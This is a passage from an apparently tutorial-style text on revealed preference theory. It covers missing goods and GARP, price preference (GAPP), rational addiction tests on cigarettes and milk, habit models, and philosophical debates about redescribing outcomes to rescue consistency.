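When two baskets have the same z, the extra good adds the same amount to the cost of both, whatever its price. That amount cancels out when the costs are compared, so any GARP violation among purchases with the same z remains.

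When the quantities differ, the analyst can choose prices that remove the conflict. For each purchase i, choose a positive price qᵢ that is greater than

pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) / (zᵢ − zⱼ)

for every purchase j with a different z. At this price, basket i costs more than every basket with less of the extra good and less than every basket with more of it. So basket i is revealed preferred to all the baskets with a smaller z and to none with a larger z. A chain of revealed preferences can then never lead to a larger z. A cycle has to end where it started, so z must stay the same all the way around, and the purchases with that z satisfy GARP by assumption. No violation is left. For the tea and coffee shopper, the formula gives 1 on Monday and −1 on Tuesday, so any Monday price above 1 works, along with any positive price on Tuesday.

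Varian says the extra good has "swamped" the comparisons. Its prices are so high that the other goods no longer affect which basket costs more, unless the baskets contain the same amount of it. The imagined shopper ranks the observed baskets by cookies first and considers tea and coffee only to break ties. By Afriat's theorem, a well-behaved utility function still fits the purchases. If several goods are missing, the analyst can swamp the comparisons with one of them and set the prices of the other missing goods at or near zero.

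Prices are often missing because many data sets record a price only when someone buys the good. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) notes that an analyst can always explain why someone didn't buy a good by supposing that its price was prohibitively high. The paper therefore examines when the recorded prices alone guarantee a violation.

Even a complete list of prices may not help if prices don't measure what the shopper gives up to buy something. *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting* (2026) models people who divide their money into separate mental accounts, where a dollar in one account can be worth more than a dollar in another. If each good has its own account, the analyst can replace its price with a *virtual price*, the real price multiplied by the value of a dollar in that account. The data always satisfy GARP when every virtual price is set to 1, because a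 basket's cost is then the number of units in it, and revealed preference can't run in a cycle from larger baskets to smaller ones and back.

### Household size as the missing variable

Varian also suggests reading z as a household trait, such as size or location. Economists often add such traits to their models to allow for differences in taste. If z is household size, u(x, z) can rank the goods differently for each size, and by the theorem, purchases by households of different sizes cannot contradict each other.

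This resembles attaching a separate label to every choice, except that z is a recorded number and one well-behaved function of x and z covers all the households. The price of z is no longer literal, because households don't buy traits such as household size. It represents how strongly the trait affects the ranking. Adams and colleagues connected this theorem to their result about changing tastes.

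The theory rules out more behavior when values of z repeat more often. Household size takes only a few values, so a large survey contains many households of each size, and GARP can still fail within each group. But exact income differs for nearly every household, so an analyst who lets tastes depend on it without restriction has almost no pairs of purchases left to compare.

### A known price and an unknown quantity

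Varian's second theorem covers the case where the analyst knows the price of the extra good but not how much of it the person bought. Utility maximization then implies nothing about the other purchases, because some set of quantities of the extra good always makes the full data satisfy GARP.

Varian's proof chose the missing quantities one at a time, making each basket large enough to be revealed preferred to the one before. Nearly three decades later, van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, showed that this isn't sufficient, because the earlier basket may also be revealed preferred to the later one. In the counterexample there is one recorded good, and the extra good always costs 1:

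| Purchase | Price of recorded good | Quantity of recorded good | Quantity of extra good under Varian's method | Quantity under van Bruggen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

With the quantities from Varian's method, the shopper bought the third basket for 20 when the second would have cost 19, and bought the second for 34 when the third would have cost 30. Each basket is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

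The theorem is still true, and van Bruggen gives a new proof. It makes each basket too expensive for *every* earlier budget, rather than making it preferred to the previous basket. Only later baskets can then be revealed preferred to earlier ones, so no cycle can form. The last column of the table uses this method. The third basket now needs more than 13 units of the extra good to be unaffordable at the second purchase, and 14 is enough.

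The order of the purchases is arbitrary, so the analyst could just as well rank the first basket highest. Varian notes that any ranking of the baskets is consistent with the data. An analyst who doesn't know how much the shopper spent on other things therefore can't refute utility maximization or use it to tell which day's basket the shopper liked better.

### Capping the missing good

These proofs can require absurd prices and quantities. If the shopper had bought 1.1 packets of cookies on Tuesday instead of 2, the choices would look rational only if cookies had a Monday price above 10, which is twice what the shopper spent on tea and coffee together. An analyst who can rule out such spending makes the theory testable again.

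Varian's third theorem assumes that z is known and that spending on the extra good at purchase t was at most eₜ. The data are then consistent with utility maximization exactly when some numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ and dₜ satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) + dₜ(zₛ − zₜ) and dₜzₜ ≤ λₜeₜ

for every pair of purchases s and t. These are Afriat's inequalities with a term for the extra good. The new unknown dₜ is the good's price multiplied by λₜ, the utility of one more unit of money. Treating this product as a single unknown keeps the inequalities linear, so a computer can easily check whether they have a solution.

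For the tea and coffee shopper, the first inequality gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ + d₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂ − d₂. Adding them gives d₁ ≥ λ₁ + λ₂ + d₂, so d₁ is greater than λ₁, and the Monday price d₁/λ₁ is greater than 1. The shopper bought one packet on Monday, so a spending cap of 1 or less makes the repair impossible.

Varian proposes measuring how important the missing variable would have to be by finding the smallest cap that would let the data pass. Here any cap above 1 works, so the measure is 1. The analyst can then judge whether that is plausible. Spending a little over 1 on cookies alongside 5 on drinks is easy to believe. If the shopper had bought 1.1 packets on Tuesday, the measure would be 10, which is much harder to believe. For a household trait, the measure would be how strongly the trait would have to affect tastes.

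Wasted money could also explain the same contradiction, and the Afriat efficiency index measures that waste. The tea and coffee data can't show which explanation is right, but Varian's measure at least quantifies the missing-good explanation.

### What a failed test rejects

Economists usually handle the missing goods by assuming that the recorded goods are weakly separable from everything else. Utility then has the form U(v(x), z), where x is the bundle of recorded goods, z is everything else, and v ranks the recorded bundles. Whatever z the shopper chooses, x must be the bundle that v ranks highest among those available for the money spent on recorded goods, so the recorded choices must satisfy GARP.

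Without separability, the shopper may prefer coffee when buying one packet of cookies and tea when buying two. A GARP violation in the tea and coffee data could mean that the shopper isn't maximizing anything, or is maximizing something that also depends on cookies. If nobody recorded the cookies, the second explanation is always possible. Varian concludes that a GARP test on part of a budget tests whether the recorded goods are separable from everything else, not whether the shopper is maximizing.

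Separability has a practical advantage. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) points out that the test remains valid even if the shopper inherits a fortune or the prices of the unrecorded goods change. Such events may change how much the shopper spends on tea and coffee, but not how the shopper ranks them. The drawback is that the results concern only that ranking, so they can't show whether a price change made the shopper better off overall.

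Separability can be tested when the data cover all the goods. Quah (2013) proved that a weakly separable utility function fits a finite data set exactly when some weakly separable ranking of a certain finite set of bundles is consistent with the purchases. A finite set has only finitely many rankings, so an analyst could in principle check them all. But the check requires records of the goods outside the group, which are missing here.

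### Taking spending into account

GARP also treats the amount spent on the recorded goods as given. *Revealed cardinal preference* (Sákovics, 2013) shows that this can hide a problem. Suppose someone buys good B when it costs 3 and good A costs 1. Later, B's price falls to 2 while A still costs 1, and the person buys A. The buyer has switched away from B after its price fell, yet the two choices satisfy GARP. Because the buyer spent only 1 the second time, the test treats B as unaffordable, so choosing A does not count as preferring it to B.

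Sákovics proposes dropping the budget and assuming that money has a constant value to the buyer over a short period. The first choice then implies that B is worth at least 2 more than A, and the second that it is worth at most 1 more, so the two choices contradict each other. This assumption is quasi-linear utility, the stricter theory that Cherchye and colleagues tried on food purchases. If the value of money may differ freely between purchases, the test becomes GARP again. Sákovics therefore suggests allowing a small range, as Varian does for spending on the missing good. With a range of 20 percent, the buyer's choices would be acceptable if B's second price had been at least 2.6.

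In a later version of *Revealed Price Preference*, Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2024) use a less restrictive test, which checks whether a shopper ranks *prices* consistently. If the basket a shopper bought at one set of prices would have cost less at another, the shopper should prefer the second set, because the same basket would leave more money for other things. The Generalized Axiom of Price Preference (GAPP) forbids cycles in these comparisons.

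Deb and colleagues prove that purchases satisfy GAPP exactly when the shopper could be maximizing a utility function of the basket and the money spent on it, with utility falling as spending rises. Quasi-linear utility is a special case. No function of this more general kind fits Sákovics's buyer, who preferred B for 3 to A for 1 but later preferred A for 1 to B for 2. B for 2 is better than B for 3, so the buyer should have preferred it to A for 1 as well.

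The proof puts a missing good back into the data, but under tight restrictions. It supposes that the shopper has the same total budget M each time and spends whatever is left on an imaginary good that always costs 1. At the prices of purchase t, the full basket from purchase s would have cost

pₜ·xₛ + M − pₛ·xₛ.

This is affordable within M exactly when pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₛ, meaning the recorded goods bought at s would have cost no more at t. M cancels out, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. So GARP for the enlarged data is the same condition as GAPP for the recorded goods.

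These restrictions rule out the cookie repair. The tea and coffee shopper spent 5 each day and so would have had the same amount left for cookies, at the same price. Each day's drinks would have cost 4 at the other day's prices, so the shopper appears to prefer each day's prices to the other's. GAPP and GARP always agree when recorded spending is constant.

GARP and GAPP can disagree when spending varies. Suppose someone buys four packets of tea when tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, then a single packet of coffee when the prices are swapped. The budgets are 8 and 2, and the budget lines don't cross, so these choices cannot violate GARP. But the tea would have been cheaper at the second prices and the coffee cheaper at the first, which violates GAPP. Deb and colleagues also give an example that satisfies GAPP but violates GARP.

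This test requires a stronger assumption about everything outside the data. A large inheritance or a change in other prices could make a sensible shopper fail it. When prices rise generally, Deb and colleagues recommend dividing the recorded prices by a price index. The index has to come from outside the purchase data. If the analyst could choose it freely, the tea and coffee shopper would pass with an assumed rise of more than 25 percent in the general price level between Monday and Tuesday, and anyone would pass with steep enough rises.

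### Price preferences in household data

Deb and colleagues tested GAPP on households in Mexican villages where a program called Progresa was paying cash to poorer families. They studied purchases of rice, kidney beans and sugar by 2,488 households that were not receiving the payments at the time. Sellers offered quantity discounts, so they used whole price schedules in their comparisons instead of a single price per good.

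Of these households, 83 percent satisfied GAPP. Most violations were small, and fewer than 4 percent of households scored below 0.95 on an index similar to Afriat's. Only 20 households faced price schedules that made a violation impossible. But no household had more than five observations and more than half had at most three, so the 83 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often random choices would satisfy GAPP.

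The test can also show which prices left a household better off. Among the households that passed, 91 percent revealed a preference for March 1999 prices over October 1998 prices. The median household could have given up at least 3.27 in March and still been as well off as in October, when median spending on the three foods was 27.48. This fits earlier evidence that sellers responded to the program by offering larger quantity discounts, which helped households that bought more.

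For Britain and Canada, Deb and colleagues used surveys that interview different households each year, so they couldn't test each household for cycles. Instead, they tested whether an unchanging mix of consumers with price preferences could have produced the spending patterns. In the British data, they ran 60 tests on overlapping six-year periods between 1975 and 1999, using three, four or five groups of goods. Only one test rejected the model at the 5 percent level. In the Canadian data, four of 72 tests had p-values of 0.05 or less, three of them in British Columbia. They consider this too few to reject the model, given the number of tests.

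### Consistent whatever is missing

Varian's theorems give conditions under which *some* values of the missing variable would make the purchases consistent. *Robust rationalization* is stricter because it requires consistency for *every* value that fits the shopper's total budget, so the analyst can't make the theory fit by choosing convenient values.

If the analyst knows total spending, this requirement can separate harmless contradictions from real ones. Suppose the tea and coffee shopper spent 20 in all on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, leaving 15 and 45 for other goods. If each of those goods cost at least half as much on Monday as on Tuesday, Tuesday's other goods would have cost at least 22.5 on Monday. That exceeds Monday's whole budget, so the purchases are consistent whatever the other goods were. But if the shopper spent 20 on both days and other prices stayed the same, each day's full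 basket would have cost 19 on the other day. The contradiction would then remain however the shopper divided the other 15 among other goods.

Every data set passes the requirement if the analyst doesn't know total spending and can assume any amount. The analyst can then assume, as in van Bruggen's proof, that totals rise so steeply from one purchase to the next that every later basket would have been unaffordable under every earlier budget.

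The test can again rule out some behavior if the prices of the missing goods stay the same and the purchases must be consistent for every possible level of total spending. This is equivalent to requiring quasi-linear utility, which Sákovics recommends on other grounds. The tea and coffee shopper fails this test because the purchases would be inconsistent if total spending were the same on both days.

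## Habit and addiction as a hidden stock

An unrecorded influence on choice can be something the shopper bought earlier, or it can build up inside the person, like a smoker's dependence on nicotine. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) wanted economists to explain changes in behavior by such accumulated stocks instead of by changes in taste. They thought economists too often attributed puzzling behavior to taste and stopped investigating. They assumed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly" between people, and looked for differences in prices, incomes and experience.

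People who listen to a lot of classical music often come to enjoy it more and then listen even more. Stigler and Becker attribute this to a growth in skill rather than a change in taste. They suppose that these people always wanted musical appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill. Listening builds skill, so each hour produces more appreciation. Since the same amount of appreciation now takes less time, people choose more of it.

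Nobody records a person's skill at appreciating music, so this stock is a hidden context variable. The explanation has content only if the analyst also specifies how the stock grows and shrinks.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, specified such a rule for addictive goods. In their model, utility depends on current consumption of the addictive good, c, on spending on everything else, and on a stock A built from past consumption. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the milk addiction paradox*, write the rule for the stock as

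A(t) = c(t − 1) + (1 − δ)A(t − 1),

where δ is the share of the stock that wears off each period. If δ is 1/4, someone who smokes ten packs a month eventually has a stock of 40, because the ten packs replace the ten units that wear off. If the smoker quits, the stock falls to 30 after a month and 22.5 after two.

Becker and Murphy assume *reinforcement*, meaning that a larger stock makes one more unit of the good more valuable. If the good is harmful, a larger stock also lowers utility overall. A heavy smoker is then worse off than a nonsmoker but gains more from the next cigarette. The smoker knows about both effects and chooses the lifetime consumption path that maximizes total utility, multiplying utility t periods ahead by βᵗ, where β is a discount factor below 1.

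When reinforcement is strong, some levels of consumption are unstable. Smoking slightly less lowers the stock, which makes smoking less attractive the next month, and so on until the person stops. A small increase can escalate in the same way. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey" and why stress can start an addiction. They also predict that addicts respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones.

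### Removing the stock from the equation

Economists can't observe the stock, but they can replace it with past consumption. This is easiest when δ = 1, because the stock is then just last period's consumption. Suppose utility is quadratic and an extra unit of money is always worth 1. At the best plan, the price of one more unit equals its value now plus its discounted effect on next period's utility:

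p(t) = a − b·c(t) + g·c(t − 1) + β[g·c(t + 1) − h − k·c(t)].

Here g is the strength of reinforcement, h and k measure the harm done by the stock, and a and b describe the ordinary value of consuming the good. Solving for c(t) gives the standard estimating equation:

c(t) = α₀ + α₁c(t − 1) + α₂c(t + 1) + α₃p(t).

The coefficient α₁ equals g/(b + βk), and α₂ is β times as large. A positive α₁ is therefore evidence of reinforcement, a positive α₂ is evidence of planning, and α₂/α₁ estimates the discount factor β. Future consumption is in the equation because smoking today makes smoking tomorrow more rewarding, which matters more to someone who plans to smoke a lot tomorrow. If δ is less than 1, the previous and next periods' prices also enter the equation.

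### Milk, eggs and oranges

Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction*, applied the standard test to goods that nobody considers addictive. They used annual Canadian data on prices and per-person consumption for milk, eggs, oranges and cigarettes, starting in the 1960s. All three foods appeared rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

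The standard test can mislead because consumption in one year usually resembles consumption in the years before and after. Suppose milk consumption has no connection to addiction or planning. Each year it keeps 90 percent of the previous year's deviation from the long-run average, plus a random shock. The test regresses this year's consumption on last year's and next year's, and both coefficients come out at 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.50. Next year's consumption helps predict this year's only because it still contains most of this year's deviation. An economist using the test would still conclude that milk is habit-forming and that milk drinkers plan ahead, with a discount factor of 1.

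National totals are especially likely to have this kind of *serial correlation* because diets and the age of the population change slowly, and adding up many people's consumption tends to make a series more persistent.

Economists usually try to avoid the problem by replacing past and future consumption with the parts that prices can predict. This works only if prices don't respond to unexplained changes in demand. Auld and Grootendorst simulated goods with no addiction and found that false positives were likely when consumption was highly serially correlated, when even a small part of the price variation was a response to demand, or when the analyst used more predictors than the equation required. They concluded that such data will "often be insufficient to differentiate rational addiction from serial correlation."

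This test has little power against inertia, which is the realistic alternative to addiction. Rational addiction is still falsifiable, since a negative coefficient on past or future consumption would count against it. The test would also have good power against random choice, because if each year's consumption were unrelated to the next, both coefficients would be close to zero and the good would rarely pass.

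### Using future prices instead

Dragone and Raggi think the standard equation is the wrong one to estimate. Infinitely many consumption paths satisfy it, but nearly all diverge, and only one is the person's best plan. On that stable path, consumption depends on past consumption and on current and future prices, so future consumption drops out of the equation. Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017), in *Is the Rational Addiction model inherently impossible to estimate?*, had already suggested that the instability of the other paths could explain the odd discount rates in published estimates.

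Dragone and Raggi estimated this version on the same Canadian data. They counted a good as rationally addictive if the coefficient on past consumption was between 0 and 1, the coefficient on the current price was negative, and the coefficient on next year's price differed from zero. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Good | Last year's consumption | Current price | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
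| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.093 (0.045) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | −0.478 (0.175) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | −0.087 (0.052) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | −0.634 (0.142) | 0.136 (0.120) |

Consumption of all four goods is persistent, but only cigarette consumption is clearly linked to next year's price. This is weak evidence that milk drinkers don't plan ahead, because the milk estimate is larger than the cigarette estimate but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The test for planning is also rather loose. A coefficient of either sign counts as evidence of planning, because people who expect a price rise might cut down early or stock up.

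### Røgeberg's objection

In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, the economist Ole Røgeberg (2004) calls rational addiction theories "empirically unfalsifiable" and argues that economists accept them because the mathematics is hard to interpret and the accompanying stories are persuasive. In a message posted by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2009), Røgeberg explains that the theory assumes people inject increasing amounts of heroin because they have planned their future consumption and found this to be the best way to manage their addiction stock.

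Defenders of the theory can reply that it makes testable predictions, especially about announced price rises that haven't happened yet. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that the earlier evidence of forward-looking behavior was fragile, and devised a better test. They examined monthly cigarette consumption in periods when a US state had passed a tax increase that was not yet in force. Consumption fell after the announcement. Inertia doesn't explain why people smoked less before the price changed, so this is much stronger evidence of planning than the correlation between one year's consumption and the next.

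The result counts against the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, but planning ahead is only part of the theory. Gruber and Kőszegi also modeled smokers who give extra weight to the present and so fail to carry out their own plans. These smokers respond to announced taxes too, and Dragone and Raggi note that no sharp test separates the two models. The difference matters for policy because a tax should reflect only the harm smokers do to others if they are carrying out a consistent plan, but there is also a case for taxing the harm they do to themselves if they lack self-control. Røgeberg (2020) explains in *Addiction Classics* that Becker and Murphy's approach implies that addiction needs no more government attention than any other consumption choice.

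Røgeberg accepts some theories with false assumptions. In *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, Nordberg and Røgeberg (2005) argue that even a bizarre theory can be a convenient summary of facts, provided economists use it only to derive what follows from those facts. By that standard, economists could forecast tax revenue with a model that accurately describes how smokers respond to prices, but an accurate forecast would not show that smoking makes smokers better off.

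### Habits with a limited memory

A model with a hidden stock rules out more behavior if the analyst limits how many past periods can affect the stock. In *Habits Revealed*, Crawford (2009) derives conditions like Afriat's for this case without assuming quadratic utility. In the one-lag version, utility depends on everything bought this quarter and on the tobacco bought last quarter. The consumer knows future prices and plans spending across all quarters, so an extra unit of money has the same value in each quarter.

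Last quarter's tobacco resembles Varian's missing good, with a known quantity but no recorded price. Crawford keeps the analyst from choosing that price freely by requiring that, with all amounts discounted to the same date,

price of tobacco today = value of smoking it today + value of its effect next quarter.

If a pack costs 5 and its effect next quarter is worth −2, smoking it today must be worth 7. The analyst then has to use the 7 when explaining this quarter's purchases and the −2 when explaining next quarter's. The purchases pass if some set of values satisfies this equation in every quarter, along with the inequalities

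uₛ ≤ uₜ + λπₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

for every pair of quarters. Here xₜ is the bundle bought in quarter t with the previous quarter's tobacco added, and πₜ contains the corresponding prices and values, adjusted for the discount factor. Unlike in Afriat's theorem, λ is the same in every quarter. For any given discount factor, the conditions are linear and a computer can check them quickly. Crawford tried factors from 0.95 to 1.

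Each added lag gives the analyst another set of values to choose. Once there are as many lags as observations, the model has no testable restrictions.

Crawford applied the test to a Spanish survey that followed households for up to eight consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1997. The sample consisted of couples in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labor force, and 2,388 of these households bought tobacco. Spending was divided into 14 groups of goods, and Crawford tested each household separately. The table compares the pass rates with those of random shoppers on the same budgets, and the last column gives Selten's predictive success.

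| Model | Households that pass | Random shoppers that pass | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| One plan for all quarters, no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| One lag for tobacco | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Two lags for tobacco | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One lag for every good | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

Allowing for a tobacco habit that lasts one quarter raises the households' pass rate from 4.6 to 24.4 percent, but it raises the pass rate of random shoppers slightly more, so the improvement isn't evidence of habits. Adding a second lag makes the test much easier for everyone, but it helps the real households more than the random shoppers, and this version has the highest predictive success of the five. More flexibility therefore doesn't always make a model less informative, although four out of five random shoppers would still pass this one.

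Crawford also tried two lags for tobacco and one for every other good. All but three households passed, but so would at least 90.9 percent of random shoppers, because this model allows everything that the model in the last row allows. Its predictive success is therefore at most about 9 points, less than that of the model with two lags for tobacco alone.

Passing the test also reveals little about a household's preferences. Among households that passed the one-lag test, the share that fitted a given discount factor varied by only about 4 percentage points across the range of discount factors Crawford tried. Crawford and Polisson (2013) prove in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* that a finite set of data on prices, interest rates and purchases can't distinguish a habit model from one in which people enjoy anticipating future consumption. So even a demanding test could not show that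 past smoking was the reason for the pattern.

For the households that failed the one-lag test, Crawford calculated the smallest changes in prices and interest rates that would make them pass. The survey didn't record what each household paid to borrow, so some error in the interest rate is plausible. For half of these households, the implied rate was within about half a percentage point of the published one on average.

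### The smallest change in taste

Adams, Crawford and their colleagues apply the same idea to taste. Since a changing taste for one good can explain almost any purchases, they calculate how much the taste would have to change. They find the shifts in the marginal utility of tobacco that satisfy Afriat's inequalities with the smallest sum of squares. Dividing each shift by the marginal utility of money gives the change in what the person would pay for one more unit of tobacco.

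They used British household spending surveys from every second year between 1980 and 2000, partly because a two-year gap gives habits time to weaken. The surveys interviewed different households each time, so they followed a generation that was 25 to 35 years old in 1980, split by whether people had left school by the minimum age. Within each education group, they compared light, moderate and heavy smokers, ranked by the share of spending that went to tobacco. This treats people at the same rank in different years as if they were the same person, which is reasonable only if smokers' ranks stayed fairly stable.

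Incomes also grew, which could have kept the budgets from crossing and so hidden any change in taste. To avoid this, Adams and colleagues estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money to afford its previous bundle at the new prices, as in the adaptive experiments.

Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over the period, but the price rise could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups without some shift in taste away from tobacco. Among light and moderate smokers, the required shift was significantly larger for the more educated group. Among heavy smokers, it did not differ significantly by education, and in several years the less educated group's smoking could be explained without a significant change from its 1980 tastes.

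Separate health surveys suggest a possible reason for the educational difference. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45 to 83 percent among the more educated and from 40 to 72 percent among the less educated. Adams and colleagues did not formally test whether this information caused the change in taste. Their method also counts anything else that made smoking less attractive without changing its price as a change in taste, and it finds only the smallest shifts that fit the data, so the actual shifts could be larger.

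Because people often smoke and drink together, Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for light and heavy drinkers, leaving out light smokers. The educational difference was now significant only among moderate smokers who drank little. People who both smoked and drank heavily needed very little change in taste at either level of education. Adams and colleagues saw this as a reason to consider restrictions such as smoking bans in pubs.

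## Making the menu part of the option

Two choices can violate the contraction condition only if they came from different menus, so an analyst who lets utility depend on the menu can explain away every violation. The analyst doesn't need to guess at a missing good or a hidden stock of past consumption, because the menu is already in the data. People also have sensible reasons to care what else was on offer, so the menu is harder to dismiss than most context variables.

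### Three reasonable people

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) gave two examples that philosophers still argue about. In the first, a guest picks a slice of cake before someone else does. The slices are x, y and z, from smallest to largest. The guest takes y when offered all three, but x when offered only x and y. The contraction condition requires the guest to take y again, since y is still there. The guest chooses x out of good manners, because he likes cake but never takes the largest slice, and y is the largest when z is gone.

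In the second example, an acquaintance invites someone home for tea, and the visitor wants to go. The acquaintance then mentions that they could have cocaine instead, and the visitor decides not to go. This breaks the same condition, because the visitor picked "not going" from three options but rejected it when the only other option was tea.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the guest's rule has to mention the menu, whereas the visitor's concern, not wanting to have tea with a drug user, has nothing to do with menus. The longer menu matters to the visitor only because it gives information about the host.

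Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace the first kind of case to an arbitrator described by Luce and Raiffa. Suppose the arbitrator divides 100 units of utility between two people and gives each 50. Now suppose the first person can't receive more than 50. The equal split is still possible, so the contraction condition requires the arbitrator to keep it. But it now gives the first person their maximum and the second only half of theirs. An arbitrator who cares about disappointment might switch to 33 and 67, which gives each person about two thirds of their maximum.

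The third reasonable person is Maurice, whom the philosopher John Broome introduced in 1991. As Filipović (2024) explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying home would be cowardly. (He considers choosing Rome over the mountains cultured, not cowardly.)

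Maurice violates *transitivity*, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. He prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to home. If he chose from all three, any choice would also violate the contraction condition, because there is another option he would choose over it if offered only those two.

Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused," because we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals or norms. Many philosophers have instead kept the consistency conditions and redescribed the options.

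### Splitting the options

To make Maurice's preferences transitive, we split staying home into two outcomes. His ranking is then:

1. home when Rome was on offer
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home when mountaineering was on offer

The same method works for the guest and the visitor. Taking y from a plate of two becomes a different option from taking y from a plate of three. Having tea when the host offered only tea becomes a different option from having tea when the host also offered cocaine.

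The problem arises when we make the menu part of every option. As with the restaurant dishes, no two menus then share an option, so the contraction condition holds only because it never applies. With three options, each of the 24 possible choice functions now fits some ranking, whereas only six did before.

Transitivity becomes empty in the same way. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he happens to hate the idea of each losing option when the winning one is available. These preferences look irrational, but the cycle disappears if we split Fiat into two options according to which alternative was on offer. Herb then ranks "Fiat when Renault was on offer" first, followed by Renault, Volkswagen, and "Fiat when Volkswagen was on offer." The same steps remove any cycle.

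An option can also be treated as different in some menus but the same in others. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add a relation that specifies when choosing an option from one menu counts as the same as choosing it from another. If it always counts as the same, the result is the ordinary theory, and if it never does, no choices can contradict the theory. In another of Sen's examples, a guest won't take the last fruit of its kind. Taking an apple from a tray with two apples then counts as the same as taking one from a tray with three, but not the same as taking the only apple. A guest who took an apple when there were two apples and a pear when there were three apples would still contradict the theory, provided there were plenty of pears both times.

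Specifying the relation requires knowing the norm, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that their framework does not refute Sen's point. Hudík writes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic way to tell when an option stays the same from one menu to another, and have relied on intuition and modeling skill.

### Broome's emptiness problem

Broome used this problem to attack a popular view of rationality that goes back to David Hume, who wrote that reason is only the slave of the passions. According to the moderate version of this view, no preference is irrational by itself, but a set of preferences can be irrational if they don't fit together. Only conditions like transitivity can then distinguish rational people from irrational ones.

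They can't do this if people may distinguish outcomes however they like, because every pattern of choice is then transitive under some description. To criticize Herb, we must claim either that the two kinds of Fiat outcome are really the same, or that they differ but he ought to be indifferent between them. Either way, we are calling a particular preference irrational by itself, which the moderate Humean says we can't do. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either accept that reason permits any pattern of choice or admit that it places some limits on basic desires.

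Broome accepts the limits. He would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier* and connects it to how good the outcomes are. If staying home really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, so Maurice may split it. Having Volkswagen on the menu doesn't change what Fiat shares will earn, so Herb presumably may not split Fiat. Under this rule, Herb violates transitivity and Maurice doesn't.

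Filipović objects that we often can't tell what counts as a justifier. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but if he stayed home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying home a worse outcome, we need to know whether it is rational for him to care about it. But we were supposed to use the rule to find that out. And if feeling silly counts, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't.

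Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, note that "rational" is ambiguous here. It could mean only that the guest's choices fit a preference for being polite. It could also mean that the preference itself is justified, and then we would have to ask when politeness is appropriate and perhaps why societies should have manners at all. Most decision theory deals only with the first meaning.

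### Rules based on the person's own preferences

In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) hopes to keep decision theory as a Humean account of practical rationality. He objects to rules like Broome's because an analyst can always imagine a preference that would make someone's choices consistent, but the person may not have it. A guest who picks a slice without looking isn't being polite, even if a polite guest would have picked the same one. On Dreier's view, we should distinguish two outcomes only if the person actually prefers one to the other.

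As Filipović explains, Dreier also requires the person's hypothetical preferences to be transitive. Maurice's new ranking places "home when Rome was on offer" above mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but he can imagine it. His preferences are transitive if he would rather be at home than on a mountain when cowardice doesn't come into it, and intransitive otherwise. Redescribed preferences can therefore fail the test, but an economist would have to ask Maurice, since no actual choice could reveal the answer.

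But Herb can pass too. He only needs to prefer "Fiat when Renault was on offer" to Volkswagen, and to have similar preferences in the other imaginary comparisons, which would fit his feelings. Filipović argues that any cyclic preferences can pass this way, and that adding imaginary preferences doesn't make Herb's real ones look more reasonable.

Baccelli and Mongin raise the practical difficulty that an analyst has to find out both whether people distinguish the outcomes and how they rank them. One doesn't settle the other, since a guest may know which slice is the polite one and not care. They think we could ask Sen's guest and visitor, but that this might not work in complicated cases such as the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Even so, they consider this rule the best available, and would use Broome's only where asking is impractical or unnecessary. They also discuss a rule derived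 from Philip Pettit's work, which distinguishes outcomes by properties that the person wants or dislikes. They expect it to lead to the same redescriptions, since those properties are the reasons for the person's preferences.

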